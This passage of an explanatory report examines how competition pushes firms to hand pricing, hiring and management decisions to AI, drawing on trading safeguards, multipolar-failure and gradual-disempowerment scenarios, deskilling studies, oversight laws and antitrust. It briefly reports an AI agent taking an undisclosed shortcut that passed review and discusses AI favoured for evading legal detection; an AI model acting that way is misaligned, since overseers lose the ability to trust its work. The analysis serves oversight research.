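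A kill switch lets a firm or an exchange cancel all of a trader's outstanding orders at once. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Using it is easier for a trading firm than for a retailer, because a trading firm can stop trading for the day. But someone must decide when to use it, and Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If many firms stopped trading during the same fall in prices, the market would lose buyers it needed.

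### Slowing the race

Limits and switches reduce the damage from errors, but they don't affect the speed race. To weaken the race, an exchange has to change how it handles orders.

An exchange can protect some orders from faster traders with a speed bump, a short delay before orders reach the market. The US exchange IEX, which the SEC approved in 2016, delays orders by 350 microseconds. The delay is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change who arrives first, but it gives the exchange time to update orders whose prices it adjusts automatically before a faster trader can trade against them at the old price. It doesn't protect ordinary quotes, because the exchange doesn't adjust their prices.

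An exchange could also protect market makers' quotes by delaying only the orders that would trade against them, giving market makers time to cancel. Quoted prices might then disappear just as investors tried to trade. The SEC rejected such a plan from the exchange Cboe EDGA in 2020, finding that the exchange hadn't shown the plan was fair to all traders.

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and carry out all matching trades at a single price. A firm with a 50-microsecond advantage would benefit from it only if the news arrived in the last 50 microseconds of a batch, which is one two-thousandth of the time. Otherwise, the market maker could cancel before the auction. Even if it failed to, the snipers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price from $100.01 towards the fund's new value of $100.05.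 Speed would be worth very little, but computers could still do the trading.

In a letter to the CFTC, they add the theoretical argument that batching would attract more standing orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. The estimated 17% saving in trading costs is also a prediction, based on the profits from races in a continuous market, not on a trial of batch auctions.

The large stock markets still mostly process orders continuously. Some exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but in 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange replaced the auctions it held every few seconds with continuous trading during the day.

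Exchanges have reasons not to end the race. Trading firms pay them for fast data and for space near the exchanges' computers, and both would be worth less if speed mattered less. An exchange also risks losing business if it alone changes its rules. US shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues at the time of writing by Aquilina and colleagues. They found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do, and pointed out that the firms that profit from the race have good reason to defend it.

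### How far the comparison goes

High-speed trading is good evidence that a Red Queen race can happen, but the prisoner's dilemma that Budish and colleagues describe is about how fast to trade, among firms that have already handed their decisions to computers. Electronic trading was so much cheaper than trading by people that many firms would probably have automated even if their rivals had not. A trading firm might therefore wish that everyone had slower computers without wanting to return to human traders.

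Few businesses outside high-speed trading lose everything by being slightly late. The slowest online sellers of allergy medicine charged the most and still had customers. Customers take time to choose an insurer, so an insurer that takes a day to assess a claim competes on price and service as well as speed. In such markets, the lag loss is smaller and firms have more room to keep people in charge. The markets most like high-speed trading are those where software picks one winner for each sale, such as online advertising auctions.

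Trading is also unusually easy to regulate, because every order on an exchange passes through a system that can delay it, reject it or halt trading. An online marketplace could similarly limit how often its sellers change their prices. But companies' hiring decisions and loan rejections don't all pass through a single system, so regulators would have to inspect each firm separately to enforce a rule about them.

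Regulators can also express a trading limit in dollars. Knight's position was thousands of times over its limit within the hour, and a computer could have detected that without diagnosing the fault. Such a limit is much harder to set for hiring, because a program that wrongly rejects good applicants may never produce a number that looks alarming.

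## How separate decisions by firms add up to lost human control

Thousands of firms are automating decisions about pricing, purchasing and hiring, and nobody can stop them all at once the way an exchange can halt trading. Each firm could in principle take its decisions back, but several writers argue that once enough firms have automated these decisions, none could do so alone, and people would have lost control of business without anyone choosing it.

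### Four versions of the argument

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story of a "production web". Companies buy AI tools that recommend management decisions, then let the tools manage staff directly. Companies that hold out fall behind. The most automated companies do business fastest with one another, and a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing comes to need nothing from companies outside the group. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts see no obvious harm. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

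Critch tells three versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies. All three end the same way because competition rewards faster production, no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Persuading one company to keep its managers would therefore change little.

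The story assumes that automated companies outcompete the rest, that they can supply one another with everything they need, and that governments can't keep up. The second assumption is the hardest to meet, since most companies today depend, directly or indirectly, on selling to people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes that comes close to this self-sufficiency. Machines in the model can make goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't reliably spot the machines that copy themselves fastest, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero, though better detection could prevent this.

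A strong objection is that competition forces a company to produce efficiently but doesn't decide who gets the proceeds. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, it would warn them that drinking water was running out, and they could pay to protect it. One reply is that the owners themselves would loosen their control. Suppose a board meets its AI manager every week to correct its priorities, while a rival board meets once a year and moves faster. To keep up, the first board meets less often. The AI follows that instruction, but it now makes more decisions the board would have rejected. All the boards might prefer to slow down together, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But if weekly meetings cost only a thousandth of a company's profit, competition would hardly force anyone to drop them.

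*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases the argument on evolution. Natural selection operates when variants differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because companies give them different goals and limits, build new versions from old ones, and copy what works. Hendrycks expects people to check AI decisions carefully at first and to stop after months or years without needing to correct one. Selection may also favour harmful traits. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Companies will also find it easier to switch off an AI that works separately than one that is built into all their daily operations.

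However, selection among firms can be slow. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue and only the automated one grows. After 20 years, it has 55% of their combined revenue if it grows by 1% a year, or 87% if it grows by 10% a year. Unless automation gives a large advantage, a rapid loss of human control would have to come mainly from managers changing their minds about automation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, emphasise growing dependence on AI. They argue that once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. The paper gives no measurements of these steps.

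Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because both need human labour. Workers can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI does their work, they lose that influence even if they keep every legal right. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%, so the loss could be large.

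The argument assumes that institutions serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments can more easily ignore citizens because they need less tax from them. This evidence is about states and may not apply to firms.

Governments could restrain companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their profits to influence governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Government support for people who have lost their jobs could also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Restraint might fail for these reasons, though many countries did eventually restrict tobacco advertising and indoor smoking.

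### How the choice becomes hard to reverse

Suppose a chain of shops hands its pricing over to AI and moves its 40 pricing specialists to other jobs. If a fifth of those still there leave each year, 13 remain after five years and four after ten. Those four haven't set a price in a decade, and nobody has kept the notes on suppliers and local customers that they used to rely on. The chain could have gone back to human pricing almost at once in the first month, but after ten years it would have to build a new department.

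The chain could hire pricing specialists from its rivals if they still employed any. But if every rival had automated too, few people with recent experience would be available, and colleges would have little reason to train more. A decision that a firm could have reversed if it had automated alone would be hard to reverse once all of them had automated.

The decline can start before AI is ready. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, which makes the handover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

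Trading partners can make it harder for a firm to return to human decisions. Once a retail chain's software can answer an offer in seconds, suppliers' software may start changing its terms every few minutes. An offer would then expire before a human buyer who needs a day to study it could respond. To return to human buying, the chain would need its suppliers to slow down as well.

Each year, the chain may be right to decide that going back to human pricing would cost more than it is worth, even if it would have been better off never automating. But it could still go back. New staff could probably learn to price boots within a few seasons, perhaps taught by AI. An insurer might need many years to train people to judge rare and complicated accidents.

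### What studies of lost skill have measured

Some of the clearest measurements of deskilling come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

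The 19 doctors were experienced. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The clinics didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of it. Three months is also too short to tell whether the loss lasts.

Pilots seem to lose some skills much faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A supervisor needs these mental skills most, although testing 16 people once can't show how quickly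 the skills fade.

The case closest to ordinary business is an accounting firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023). Its accountants had relied for years on software that kept track of clients' long-term assets. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that they had lost much of their ability to do the work themselves, which neither they nor their managers had noticed. This single case doesn't show how often an entire industry would forget how to do something.

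### Owners who keep the right to decide

An owner who has handed decisions to AI can still change its goals or replace it, but this right may give the owner little control. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows too little to judge a subordinate's proposal will often just accept it, which leaves real authority with the subordinate.

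A simplified version of their model applies to AI. Suppose the right decision is worth B to the owner and the wrong one nothing. With probability E, the owner learns enough to choose correctly. Otherwise the owner accepts the AI's proposal, which is right with probability α. The decision is then worth, on average,

EB + (1 − E)αB.

Raising E adds value at the rate (1 − α)B, so the owner gains less from understanding a decision when the AI is better. If learning costs BE²/2, the owner's best choice is E = 1 − α. The owner then personally judges half the decisions if the AI is right half the time, but only 5% if it is right 95% of the time, despite keeping the right to overrule all of them.

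The owner earns more with the second AI, about 0.95B per decision after the cost of learning, compared with 0.63B. Losing real authority does harm only if the AI later gets worse and the owner doesn't notice. A retailer that makes a thousand pricing decisions a week would examine 50 and soon see the problem. A company that makes 20 major investments a year would examine one, and might wait years to learn whether that investment was a mistake.

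Owners can also dismiss an AI that performs badly, but the only available replacement may be another AI. Competition between AI suppliers would still give owners some power, but it wouldn't put people back in charge of the decisions. Wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

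A firm may even have reason to let AI make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several decision-makers review a choice in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce one. The reviewer with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. If a manager corrects 30% of errors and spoils 2% of good decisions, the ratio is 15. An AI that corrects 60% and spoils 3% has a ratio of 20, so it should review the manager's work. Hadfield and Koh thought in 2025 that people should usually still go last, but that this was not inevitable. The firm also decides what counts as an error, so it may not count harm to outsiders.

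### What people need in order to supervise

As AI takes over tasks, the people who used to do them may become its supervisors. At the software company that doubled its engineers' output, for example, each reviewer had more to check. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that supervising AI effectively takes knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, which is close to the definition of human oversight used here.

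In one test, the laboratory asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. A retailer's AI could forecast demand for every shop from one typical shop, and its forecasts would look fine until customers in different towns began to want different things.

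Checking how AI agents reached an answer can take far longer than checking the answer itself. Passi and Singh describe five agents that received a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh found that developers tend to provide approval prompts and pause buttons, and put less effort into helping people understand what the AI has done. Supervisors can then become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent. The scientists in this study were experts who tested AI on set tasks and had time to investigate afterwards. A shop manager with less expertise and more decisions to check would probably find supervision harder, but the study doesn't measure that.

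Better AI could make supervision easier. Another AI could read all 90 messages in seconds and point out a shortcut like the one with the fly. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring one another. If so, people could correct an AI without being able to do its work by hand, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that human control must decline.

But the AI reviewer may share the first AI's blind spots, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's shop. Asking an AI to explain its own work isn't reliable either, because its account may be incomplete or wrong, as Passi and Singh note. A company could use reviewers from different developers and test them with planted errors. When the reviewers disagreed, a person would still have to judge which was right, using knowledge that automation tends to erode.

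### Why markets may punish bad delegation too late

Firms that hand over the wrong decisions should lose money, and more careful competitors should replace them. But this correction works less well when mistakes are rare.

Suppose 20 automated companies each grow 3% a year faster than their human-run rivals, but each has a 2% chance every year of making an error that destroys it. If the errors are independent, about 16 survive for ten years. Each survivor has grown 34% relative to its rivals, so the group has gained about 10% relative to those rivals, despite the failures.

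Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent, within a firm or across several, are likely to make correlated mistakes. If all 20 companies use the same AI and would make the fatal error together, there is an 82% chance that none of them fails in ten years. In that case, managers elsewhere would see 20 successes and no warning. The automated companies would eventually fail, but by then many of the human-run firms that could have replaced them might have closed or automated.

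### A market that settles down

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a model in which the market eventually settles, whereas the arguments so far predict that competition will keep pushing firms to change. In the model, every firm lets its own AI choose a business model from an enormous catalogue, and each AI learns only from the results of its own choices. The market reaches a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each AI predicts the results of its usual choices almost perfectly and chooses the option it predicts will be best. Its predictions about options it has never tried can still be wrong, and it has no reason to test them.

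In the paper's example, two firms sell the same product, which costs 10 per unit to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each firm's AI starts with profit estimates of 837, 778 and 534 for these options, so it chooses 22.5. Without the random noise that the example adds to prices, each firm then earns about 1,013. A firm would earn 1,125 by producing 30 units while its rival stayed at 22.5, but neither AI ever tries it. Both firms benefit from not discovering this, because each would earn only 900 if both produced 30. Customers would then pay 40 per unit instead of 55.

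This is a form of mutual gain, and it leaves the firms' managers able to intervene. They can restart the learning process by adding a new business model to the catalogue. The paper shows that they may sensibly choose not to. It assumes that a manager searches for a cheaper way of doing business only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the yearly saving if it does, and K is the cost of the search and of any disruption or retaliation. The market takes d years to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to high profits instead of a price war. V is the value of the firm if nothing changes, and δ is today's value of a dollar received next year.

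Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and δ is 0.95, so V is 2,000. A search has a 50% chance of finding a saving of 10 a year, the market takes a year to settle, and ω is 80%. The left side is 57 and the right side is K + 50, so the manager will search only if K is below 7. If the firm earned half as much, the manager would accept a cost of up to 32. People therefore have less reason to disturb the AI's routine when it is more profitable. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because in it a firm earns nothing between a successful search and the market settling.

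A firm in a settled market might still launch new products every month under a business model that never changes, so a stream of new products isn't evidence of a Red Queen race. We would have to see whether firms keep adopting business models that are new to them. Both accounts could also be right at different times, if firms race to automate and settle down once they have. The German petrol stations partly fit this pattern, since undercutting almost stopped after both neighbours had adopted pricing software.

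The paper assumes that only people can notice what is missing from the catalogue, though it leaves open how long this will remain true. This assumption is becoming harder to defend as AI produces more original research. If AI could add options by itself, the market might not need people to break its routine. The paper also predicts that more of the new ideas will come from start-ups, which have no comfortable profits to protect.

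## Rules and agreements that would let firms keep human control

What it would take for firms to keep people in charge of their decisions depends on which game they are in. One way to compare the games is to imagine a yearly fee for handing over, and ask how large it must be before keeping control is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. The fee must exceed both T − R and P − S. With the numbers used earlier, this gives:

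| Game | Fee needed | Weaker remedy that might work |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | More than 4 | Evidence that the rival is keeping control |
| Chicken | More than 4 | A payment from one firm to the other |
| Prisoner's dilemma | More than 6 | A credible threat to retaliate |
| Mutual gain | More than 14 | None that the firms would choose themselves |

### Reassuring a rival

In a stag hunt, the firms need no fee if each can convince the other that it is keeping human control. In the example, a firm keeps human control if it thinks there is at least a 4/9 chance (about 44%) that its rival will too.

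Suppose a firm puts that chance at 40%, and its rival then passes an outside audit. The audit is far from perfect. It passes 90% of firms that have kept control, but also 30% of those that haven't. The pass still raises the chance to

(0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%,

so the firm keeps its people. If it had started at 20%, the same audit would have raised the chance to only 43%, just short of the threshold.

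A firm's promise to keep humans in control is weak evidence that it will, because firms that plan to automate make the same promise. Better evidence would be hard to fake, such as how many planted errors the firm's reviewers catch. Firms should publish these results, because a firm that trusts its rival may still worry that the rival doesn't trust it back.

Honest disclosure can also speed up the race. The Italian firms in the experiment by Cullen and colleagues became more likely to plan to use robots after learning how many rivals had automated. A public register of human oversight would therefore work best while most firms still have people overseeing decisions.

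### Penalties and threats

In the prisoner's dilemma, reassuring a firm that its rival will keep control changes nothing, because the firm earns 6 more by handing over control whatever its rival does. A fee of 7 for handing over would reverse this. A firm that handed over would then earn 99 instead of 100 if its rival kept control, and 83 instead of 84 if its rival also handed over. Both firms would therefore keep control, pay no fee, and earn 100 each instead of 90.

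A fine has the same effect only if the regulator is likely enough to detect the breach. Under the European Union's AI Act, most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of €30 million. If the breach earned the firm €6 million a year, that fine would outweigh the gain only if the regulator had more than a one in five chance of catching the firm each year.

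Firms that meet year after year might not need a regulator. Suppose each threatens to hand over permanently if the other does, and values next year's profit at δ times this year's. A firm that breaks ranks gains 6 this year and loses 10 in every later year. The threat deters it if

10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6,

which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 6/16 = 0.375. Most firms care about next year's profit much more than that, so restraint looks easy to sustain.

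However, the rival has to notice a breach. If it has a chance q of noticing each year, the condition becomes 10qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6. With δ at 0.9, q must be at least about 7%. Restraint can therefore survive slow detection, but a manager who approves every AI recommendation can look the same from outside as one who makes the decisions. Firms may also suspect each other wrongly, and permanent retaliation would then end the restraint that the threat was meant to protect.

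The threat of retaliation also weakens if the first firm to automate keeps the customers it wins. In the example, each firm earns 90 after both automate. If the first firm permanently keeps the 10 it gained by moving first, it still earns 100 after its rival retaliates, the same as before it automated, so the threat doesn't deter it.

If firms could easily reverse automation, a milder threat would be enough. One year of retaliation followed by a return to human control would deter a firm whose δ is at least 0.6, and a mistake would cost only a year's profits. But firms can't recover the money they spend on software, and a firm that has dismissed its pricing staff can't rebuild the department a year later. Retaliation can therefore only deter firms that haven't yet automated, and one failure of deterrence may end human control in the market for good.

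Restraint can also fail if both firms know when it will end. Suppose they know that the software will be good enough in 2030 for both to automate whatever happens. Then the threat of retaliation can't deter either firm from automating in 2029, because its rival will automate the next year anyway. Since both firms can expect automation in 2029, the threat fails in 2028 too, and so on back to the present. This is less of a problem when the firms are uncertain about the date.

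In a game of chicken, one firm might pay the other not to automate. The firm that expects to automate alone would earn 104, and its rival 91. If the rival paid it 6 to keep its people, the firm would earn 106 and the rival 94. However, a competition authority would probably object to a firm paying a competitor not to use better technology.

Ogbo and colleagues model a different bargain, in which two firms agree to choose different technologies and the one with the more profitable technology compensates the other. They simulated 100 firms that tend to copy successful ones. Rewarding firms that kept such agreements produced more coordination than spending the same budget on punishing those that broke them, especially when the budget was small. In one version, coordination fell when more of the reward budget went to getting firms to sign and less to those that complied. A government that wanted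 to subsidise human oversight might therefore do better to pay firms that prove they review decisions than firms that only pledge to. However, the agreement in the model would preserve human control at only one of the two firms.

### When only outsiders lose

In the mutual-gain example, outsiders lose 10 and the firms gain only 6, so a rule that stopped both handovers would be worth having. If outsiders lost less than 3 from each handover instead of 5, the same rule would do more harm than good.

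Making the firms pay for this harm wouldn't stop them, but it would put them in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. They would then have reason to support a rule they would otherwise oppose.

Businesses tend to oppose rules that protect outsiders. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325*, an analysis of a bill on pricing algorithms, lists more than 40 organisations in support of the bill. The state chamber of commerce, 15 allied organisations and the California Business Roundtable opposed it. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. This opposition fits mutual gain, although firms in any game may oppose a rule they think is badly written.

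### Real review or only a signature

Most existing laws on human oversight cover decisions that can seriously harm individuals, such as rejecting a job applicant. They mostly leave out the pricing, purchasing and invoice decisions that make up much of a firm's daily work.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring real oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, the Act sets no minimum time for each decision, and a reviewer who handles 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each.

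These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from EU governments. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which lists employment and credit assessment among the postponed uses.

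Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

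The word "solely" gives a firm a reason to have a person sign off on automated decisions. European regulators say a token sign-off doesn't count as human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. But an applicant can hardly prove that a loan officer clicked "approve" without thinking. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that in May 2026 the European Parliament was still working on separate changes to data protection law.

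Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, avoids the problem with "solely" by applying a firm's duties whenever an AI output materially influences a decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance or health care, even if a person signs it. The law also defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, considers the available evidence, understands the main factors behind the output, and does not "default to the system output".

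This covers knowledge, information and authority, but not time, the fourth condition of human oversight. A firm also owes the review only after it has harmed someone and that person asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". By the time a rejected applicant asks, the employer may have filled the job. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and people can't sue under it themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

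Other states have weaker or different requirements. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate, but it doesn't require a person to review the decisions. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, exempt a firm if someone who understands the output also considers other information and can change the decision. Firms can therefore use human review to avoid the other duties, and a regulator would have to check that the review is real.

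Company law requires people at the top of a company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every director must be a human being. Britain requires at least one human director, and Germany requires human members on a company's management board. Directors must exercise reasonable care, and Delaware courts expect them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks.

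But directors have always been able to delegate. A board that leaves pricing to a department can just as easily leave it to software. Delaware directors are liable for failed monitoring only if they acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove. These laws ensure that somebody is answerable for the company, but they protect directors' formal authority much better than their actual control over decisions.

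### Laws on pricing algorithms

Laws on pricing software protect customers, and none of the main ones requires a person to approve a price. California's AB 325, in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids firms from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal agreement, or from coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. An algorithm is common if two or more firms use it and it draws on competitors' data (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*). Lawmakers dropped a broader ban on algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

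California's AB 325 targets agreement through shared software. It doesn't affect a firm that uses its own software, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The law would therefore probably not cover tacit collusion between two neighbouring petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned that undercutting the other is unprofitable.

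New York has gone further by banning tools that combine data from several landlords to recommend rents. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that firms can be liable even without proof of harm. A separate New York law makes firms tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per violation. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* reports that Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have also restricted some pricing practices, and that New York lawmakers are considering replacing the disclosure rule with a broader ban.

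A retailer could comply with all of these laws and employ nobody in its pricing department. That may be reasonable, because if the harm is high prices, a law against high prices is more useful than one that requires a manager to approve prices.

### What a mandate costs

Requiring review everywhere would waste a lot of money. In the earlier invoice example, the improved AI gets 200 of 100,000 invoices wrong. Reviewing all of them costs $250,000 and catches 150 errors, or about $1,670 per error caught. Each error costs the company $200, so the review is worthwhile only if each error also costs outsiders at least $1,470. Paying a supplier the wrong amount probably doesn't cost outsiders that much, but wrongly refusing someone a mortgage easily could.

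A law based on counting signatures also doesn't measure the quality of review. A regulator could instead ask firms to plant errors, as Yin and colleagues proposed, and report how many their reviewers catch.

### Liability and insurance

Liability could lead firms to identify worthwhile reviews themselves, without a regulator needing to know their error rates. If the invoice company had to fully compensate outsiders for its errors, it would add their losses to its own and review whenever the total exceeded $1,670 per error.

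But many victims never find out that software caused their loss. If only one in ten claims, damages would have to be ten times the harm to have the same effect. A small firm can also go bankrupt before it has paid. Suppose a firm worth $1 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10,000.

Liability doesn't necessarily favour human decision-makers either. If staff get 2% of decisions wrong, AI gets 0.2% wrong and each error costs $1,000 in damages, liability makes using the AI worth an extra $18 per decision to the firm, on average. Liability encourages firms to make fewer errors, which is often what outsiders want, but it doesn't necessarily encourage them to keep humans in control.

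Recent changes to liability law have been mixed. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case when AI harmed them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so makers of defective AI will be liable for injuries, damaged property and lost data whether or not they were negligent. The directive doesn't cover the purely financial loss of someone whom a lender wrongly rejects, and it places liability mainly on the maker rather than the firm that handed the decision to AI.

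In May 2025, a US federal judge allowed older job applicants to pursue a joint age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. Making suppliers liable could be useful because a supplier sees results from many employers and may spot a pattern that no single employer could.

Mandatory insurance could turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly cost. If the firm worth $1 million had to insure against the full $50 million loss, its premium would be around $500,000 a year unless it could show that it had reduced the risk. The insurer would then have its own reason to check whether the firm's reviewers actually examine the decisions they are given.

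Some insurers have so far avoided the risk. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Exclusions may make firms more careful, because firms must bear their own losses, but victims of a firm that can't pay get nothing. Other companies, including Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began offering AI cover in 2025. This cover is hard to price because serious failures are rare and many customers may use the same model and suffer the same failure at once.

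### What competitors may agree on

Firms that want to agree to keep humans in control must also obey antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. US courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which they decide whether each one harms competition on balance.

AI developers have already run into this problem. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the case rests largely on an essay by Dario Amodei and the other leaders' public support for it on the same day. The subscribers say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't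 object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while Sam Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies later sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to create one.

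Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that officials are allowed to weigh safety against competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' professional society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence.

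Firms currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. CEI, a free-market research group, complains that the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines at the end of the previous administration without replacing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were working on a new version in July 2026. Lawfare describes other options, including a legal safe harbour for safety work and an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

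Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter AI developers from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. Ordinary businesses could face the same problem. Suppose two insurers agree that a trained person will read every large claim before either firm rejects it, and that an auditor will publish how many planted errors each firm's reviewers catch. The insurers would still compete on premiums, service and the number of policies they sell. Such an agreement seems much safer under antitrust law than one on premiums or on how many claims to process.

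The audit would have to leave out commercial secrets. American Action Forum points to the US government's case against Agri Stats, which allegedly circulated sensitive data that helped meat producers raise prices and cut output.

Some agreements would be hard to classify. If two online shops agreed to change their prices only once a day, a court would worry that they were agreeing about how to compete on price. Yet in the earlier allergy-pill example, prices were lower when both shops moved at the same speed. An agreement to avoid AI altogether would be riskier still, since it could deny customers the benefit of lower costs. Firms that need a binding rule are therefore safer asking the government for one than writing it themselves.

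### Rivals outside the rule

A rule that binds only some competitors can leave the firms it binds worse off than no rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, both firms earn 90 without a rule. If a law makes one firm keep its people while a foreign rival automates, that firm earns 84 and the rival earns 106. A firm in this position has good reason to oppose a national rule and support an international one, even if it sincerely wants to keep human control.

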